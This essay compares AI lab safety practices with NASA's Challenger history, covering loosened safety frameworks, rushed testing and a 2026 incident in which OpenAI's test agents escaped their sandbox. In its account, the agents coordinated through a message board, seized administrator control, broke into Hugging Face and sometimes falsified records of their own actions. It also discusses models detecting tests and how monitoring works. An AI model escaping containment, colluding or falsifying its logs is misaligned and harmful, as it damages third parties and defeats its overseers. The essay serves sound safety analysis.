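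Replacing the benchmarks with a survey resembles NASA's shifting standard for turbine blades, with two differences. First, the benchmarks were a shortcut for ruling out danger, so reaching them did not show that the model had crossed the real threshold. Second, Anthropic did not want to depend on such subjective judgments, so it prepared the extra safeguard anyway, a written assessment of whether the model might sabotage the company's work. It published the assessment only after the launch, but the ambiguous result did lead to more scrutiny.

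Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but he thought its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for a more capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version. Another outside tester, Apollo Research, could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The Apollo essay proposes giving outside testers at least 60 business days. It also proposes that a separate team check any testing software a model has worked on, using a different model or no AI at all. The second proposal would be much cheaper, and it directly addresses the self-debugging problem.

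Anthropic's openness also counts in its favour. NASA's launch director did not know that Thiokol had objected, whereas anyone can read about the risks Anthropic accepted. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave the company credit for this but replied that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the errors posed no significant risk at that level of capability, but that the same standard of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models. NASA's cycle also began when people recorded a fault and accepted it. Whether the comparison applies now depends on whether Anthropic holds later models to the higher standard it says they need.

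### Four ways to drift

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument about the whole industry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare Challenger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and find four mechanisms that they think are also at work in AI labs.

Barkett and colleagues use Challenger to illustrate production pressure, which reversed the burden of proof at NASA. AI labs compete with one another, and their governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, so a test that might delay a release looks like a drawback. Barkett and colleagues say that people who argue for caution now have to justify slowing down, as they did at NASA. This is plausible, but the evidence they give is thin. Three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier, and one of those is a theoretical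 model of an AI race, so none of the three can show how a lab decides on a release today.

Labs may also draw false assurance from past success, treating good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Each release without a catastrophe then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. Past success is even weaker evidence for a lab than it was for NASA in one respect, because a new model can do things the last one could not, while the shuttle stayed much the same from flight to flight. But millions of people use a popular model, so a lab learns far more about common failures than NASA could from 24 flights. Heavy use reveals much less about rare disasters, or about abilities that no earlier model had.

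The paper illustrates structural secrecy with Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and confusing instruments gave the operators a wrong picture of the reactor. They had also grown used to handling small faults informally, without reporting them, so information that existed in the plant never reached people who could act on it. In AI labs, safety teams, product teams and executives likewise see different information. Staff who attack a model to find its flaws may document them without having any power to change the outcome. The paper's main evidence is that safety researchers have resigned in public, but such resignations often reflect a different problem. Leike had argued with senior management and lost. Because his bosses knew his view and disagreed with it, his case fits Perrow's emphasis on power better than Vaughan's emphasis on information that gets lost.

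The Boeing case concerns oversight. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design and added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down. During development the company gave MCAS more authority and let it depend on a single sensor, approving each change. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled its engineers' concerns. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification at AI labs, which write their safety frameworks, run the tests and decide what the results mean. The Opus 4.6 card supports this, since an internal team reviewed the findings but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework made the decision. However, "erosion" fits the aviation regulator, which lost independence it once had, better than it fits AI labs, which have had hardly any outside oversight from the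 start.

### What they would change

Since normalisation works through people who follow the rules, Barkett and colleagues doubt that more rules alone will help. They want safety staff to report through a separate line from the people who want to ship, and to have the authority to halt a release without being overridden by them. They also say that anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer, and that the objection should be passed upwards outside the normal chain of command. They want labs to treat past releases as "precedent rather than proof", gather fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models, and widen access in stages, only when there is positive evidence that the next stage is safe.

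Challenger suggests which of these measures would matter. Written answers might have helped in 1978, when Ray's memo went unanswered. By 1985, however, NASA was signing waivers for every flight, and the paperwork made the risk look settled. An engineer with authority to halt the launch could have changed the outcome on January 27. Fresh evidence would have helped even earlier, because NASA's reviews kept relying on old analyses of the O-rings.

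It is also the hardest remedy to apply to AI. NASA could have tested cold rubber in a laboratory, but nobody yet has a test that shows a highly capable model is safe. If a lab has to produce such proof and cannot, it must either stop or accept weaker evidence and call it proof. Accepting weaker evidence would restart the process the rule was meant to prevent. An independent body that decides how much evidence is enough would make that less likely. The paper also calls for outside evaluators with their own funding and with access that does not depend on a lab's goodwill.

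### A view that Vaughan rejected

Some of these writers cite Vaughan for an explanation closer to the one she started with and later abandoned. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* credits her with the theory, then says that information about the risk "flowed upward" and that managers under pressure overruled the engineers. That describes the half hour at Thiokol fairly well. But Vaughan argued that over the previous nine years, the seriousness of the problem was lost as information passed up to managers, and that engineers had accepted the damage too.

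Barkett and colleagues explicitly reject amoral calculation as an explanation for the Challenger launch and write that the people who approved it sincerely believed it was safe. Yet when discussing remedies, they say that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns for commercial reasons. If so, Boeing is a poor example of honest people misled by routine. It may still be a good argument for outside regulation, which would be needed whether people misjudge risks or knowingly accept them.

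### A seal with a specification

The shuttle's O-rings had a specification that allowed no burning, but AI labs have few standards of that kind. The Apollo essay criticizes the lack of a protocol at any lab or regulator for when a model may help build its own tests, so Anthropic had none to break. Barkett and colleagues argue that the lack of standards makes things worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the norm, and practices that would look deviant against a mature standard never do. That may be true, but this process differs from the one Vaughan described and is harder to detect. Her theory applies most clearly where a lab has written down its own limit, as Anthropic did with its benchmark scores.

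Inspectors could also measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch. Odd behaviour in an AI model is harder to define, let alone measure, and unlike an O-ring, a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Barkett and colleagues say this should increase the concern. It should also reduce confidence in the diagnosis, because an outsider who cannot measure the anomalies cannot easily show that a lab has begun to tolerate more of them.

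Perhaps the best reason to expect AI labs to do better is that they know this history. They employ many safety researchers, and some labs warn about the dangers of their own products more loudly than their critics do. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. The Columbia disaster supports their argument, since NASA had the Challenger report to learn from and still lost a second shuttle in much the same way.

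The paper only partly acknowledges a weakness in its choice of cases. All three ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They concede that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry it examined, from railways to hospitals. If it is that common, finding it at an AI lab would be little help in judging how close the lab is to a catastrophe.

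Vaughan could read NASA's internal documents only because seven people had died. Outsiders studying AI labs rely on system cards, published policies and accounts from former employees. Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is not conclusive, since researchers might also resign, and policies might also change, at companies that were learning as they went. They suggest checking whether labs revise their policies after new safety findings or after a competitor's move.

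## Does the record of the labs show safety standards giving way to deadlines and competition?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a lab is learning or normalizing deviance. A lab that is learning would change its safety rules after discovering something new about safety, usually by making them stricter or more precise. A lab that is normalizing deviance would loosen its rules after competitive events, such as a rival's release, and its clauses that let competition affect safeguards would become more entrenched. They call this only a "partial discriminator" and leave the comparison to future work.

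The timing of a policy change is weak evidence that competition caused it. Rivals release models so often that almost any change comes within a few weeks of a release, and a lab may learn something about safety in the same month. The lab's stated reason helps, but any company would rather describe a change as a lesson learned than as a concession to a competitor.

### Rules that make room for rivals

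OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and sharpened competition. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

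One argument for the clause is that OpenAI protects few people by withholding a dangerous ability that is already available elsewhere. But the clause shifts attention from whether a model is safe to whether it makes matters much worse, and it lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. It fits the normalization pattern because a competitor's release triggers it. Still, the clause only permits OpenAI to weaken safeguards, and doesn't show that it has weakened any.

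In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It also promised that before training models at one level of danger, it would define its tests for the next. Later versions dropped the promise about tests, which had guarded against NASA's mistake of working out how much erosion an O-ring could survive only after the rings had begun to burn.

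In February 2026 Anthropic also gave up the promise to stop on its own. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also said that tests for dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, as its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had that month.

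Anthropic gave one reason from each side of the test. Ambiguous results are new information about safety, but on their own they are a reason for more caution, so it was the argument about competitors that justified the looser rule. Even so, this doesn't look much like what Vaughan found at NASA, where people did not think they were lowering a standard. Anthropic knew it was withdrawing a promise and said so. The test can show that a lab yielded to competition, but not whether it did so through gradual drift or by a deliberate choice, which is easier for outsiders to dispute.

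### Days instead of months

Reports of hurried testing at OpenAI go back to GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. The Sun Journal, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that safety staff felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a party for the product. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the staff had nine days for the testing, and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference.

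In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's models now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, partly automated tests. That may be right, since automation can make a test shorter without making it less thorough. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

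The most direct evidence of deadline pressure is from 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story whose reporters had seen the messages. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. A company spokesman quoted in 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) replied that OpenAI took every safety report seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but conceded that it needed to improve faster.

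If the story is accurate, those executives resemble the managers on the Challenger teleconference more than the NASA officials who never heard about a problem, because they received the warning and put the schedule first. Their full reasoning is not public, though, and they may have thought the existing precautions were good enough.

### Six weeks of warnings

In July 2026, months after those emails, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Of the events at labs so far, this one most closely resembles the O-ring erosion, because OpenAI had seen the same kind of behaviour several times before it did serious harm.

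OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving notes for other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had permitted. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using shared software to exchange messages and get further into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

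A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Responders found on July 5 that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders shut the software down, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

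NASA had also responded to damage by fixing a part and flying again. OpenAI repaired the software without working out why its agents kept cooperating to get around restrictions, so the repair left the cause in place. Structural secrecy seems to have played a role too. The staff who responded on June 27 knew about the message board. Its existence was not apparent to the leaders handling the July 5 response, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report. OpenAI wrote in this account that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote "could have".

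OpenAI's case lacks one part of Vaughan's cycle, in which NASA treated each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. OpenAI's warnings covered six weeks, compared with nine years at NASA, and nothing published so far shows anyone arguing that the agents' earlier escapes had been harmless and that later ones would be too. The June 27 decision may have reflected a habit of tolerating misbehaviour during tests, or a single misjudgment by whoever was on duty.

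The answer depends on what the staff were thinking, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. The commission on Challenger could question Mulloy and Lund, but outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not supply the missing reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, covered what the agents did, and OpenAI's response was outside its scope. OpenAI also set the review period to begin on June 26, which excluded the warning in late May.

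In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that this focus on the agents can hide management's decisions and even give the company a defence. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Some of the states have issued subpoenas, so they may obtain the kind of internal records that Vaughan had for NASA.

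### A security failure or a warning shot?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see the attack mainly as a security problem. They argue that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how labs govern themselves. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

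OpenAI's own findings support them about July. It already had software that read the reasoning of its models and flagged dangerous plans, and it used this on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests in question. It later estimated that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The two employees who wrote to executives had complained about this very gap. (Some allowance for hindsight is fair here, as warnings that come to nothing rarely reach a newspaper.)

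METR's investigators were more struck by the agents' own behaviour. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack, often after recognising that it was outside their assigned task. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. On this view, better monitoring would have stopped this attack but might not stop a later one by more capable agents.

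The two readings disagree mainly about how long the known protections will keep working. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some small falsification. This is a reason to doubt that monitoring is enough on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider control an unsolved problem, but they expect investing in it to help more than trying to give agents better goals. Their reading is more damaging to OpenAI in the comparison with Challenger, because it means the company had a workable safeguard and had not switched it on.

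### Stricter rules and delayed models

OpenAI tightened its rules afterwards. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. It was also delaying Astra, its next major model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. It now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning during tool use in training or testing if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In September it disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

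One of the new rules shifts the burden of proof. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June 27 test continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it. The new rule requires staff to show that it is safe to continue, which is the standard Thiokol's engineers thought applied to them until the night before Challenger's launch.

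These changes count as learning under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, but they are weak evidence of the lab's usual habits, since NASA also stopped flying and reformed itself after Challenger. The lab's response to near misses that the public doesn't know about is better evidence. After the one on July 5, OpenAI resumed testing within two days.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI acted on an internal result before the model had caused any public harm, at a time of intense competition. But regulators and the press were watching the company closely by then, and the delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out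 in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The time might still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix something, but it is a small sacrifice for slowing the race.

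| Date | Change | What came before | Lab's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release | Stronger competition, including from DeepSeek | A rival's release can change the risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone | Ambiguous test results and continued competition | Stopping alone would achieve little |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires more monitoring | The attack on Hugging Face | Its safeguards had not covered internal tests |
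| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | The model fell short of its standards |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays a training run | No incident, according to Amodei | Time to improve security and alignment |

Both of the looser rules are written policies that apply to future models, while two of the three stricter steps are one-time decisions that don't commit a lab to doing the same again. A few cases can't establish a trend, and competition isn't the only thing that differed between the years. A willingness to delay doesn't rule out normalization either, since NASA often delayed launches while it continued to accept the O-ring problem.

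### Outsiders with a desk inside

Both labs have also given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

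This could help with structural secrecy, because people who work inside a lab can notice problems that managers would not think to report. NASA's outside safety panel could rarely do that on its occasional visits. But the labs still choose whom to admit. METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they wrote in their Hugging Face report that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stood by their conclusions and said that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to them.

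### The people who left

Former employees have supplied much of the public evidence of declining standards. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that its safety culture and processes had come second to "shiny products". Fortune (2024) covered his criticism along with several other departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier and now runs the AI Futures Project, said after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's security was poor and its training careless, but that other labs were not much better. Barkett and colleagues find several such accounts of standards eroding as one release after another passed without visible harm. They propose putting these accounts on a single timeline with policy changes and competitive events.

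A dispute in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a departure. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its policies on sensitive information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), but it did not publish the details.

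Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account of their firing. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR as OpenAI's technical contact, said his superiors had objected to how he did it. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak worked on it. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked for that access to be removed, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

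Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts without the evidence it has kept private. The researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to drop METR, but METR was among the evaluators it admitted in November. They also feared that colleagues would stop raising concerns. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell what is still safe to say.

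People who leave and speak out are not a fair sample of a lab's staff. Those who think standards are slipping have more reason to resign and speak publicly than those who are satisfied. Legal and financial pressure can bias the sample the other way by keeping critics quiet. Until May 2024, Vox reported, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. The number of critical resignations is therefore a poor measure of how common the criticism is, but a specific claim, such as the one about the emails, can be checked against documents.

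The silence of employees who stay is no better as evidence. On Vaughan's account, the engineers at NASA and Thiokol did not experience the years before Challenger as a decline, because each decision followed from the one before and newcomers learned the current practice as normal. Some employees who stay do speak up. According to the letter, 394 people at OpenAI signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", evidently worried about how fast the technology was moving. Vaughan's theory concerns whether they now let a test run that they would have stopped two years ago, which is harder to see from the inside.
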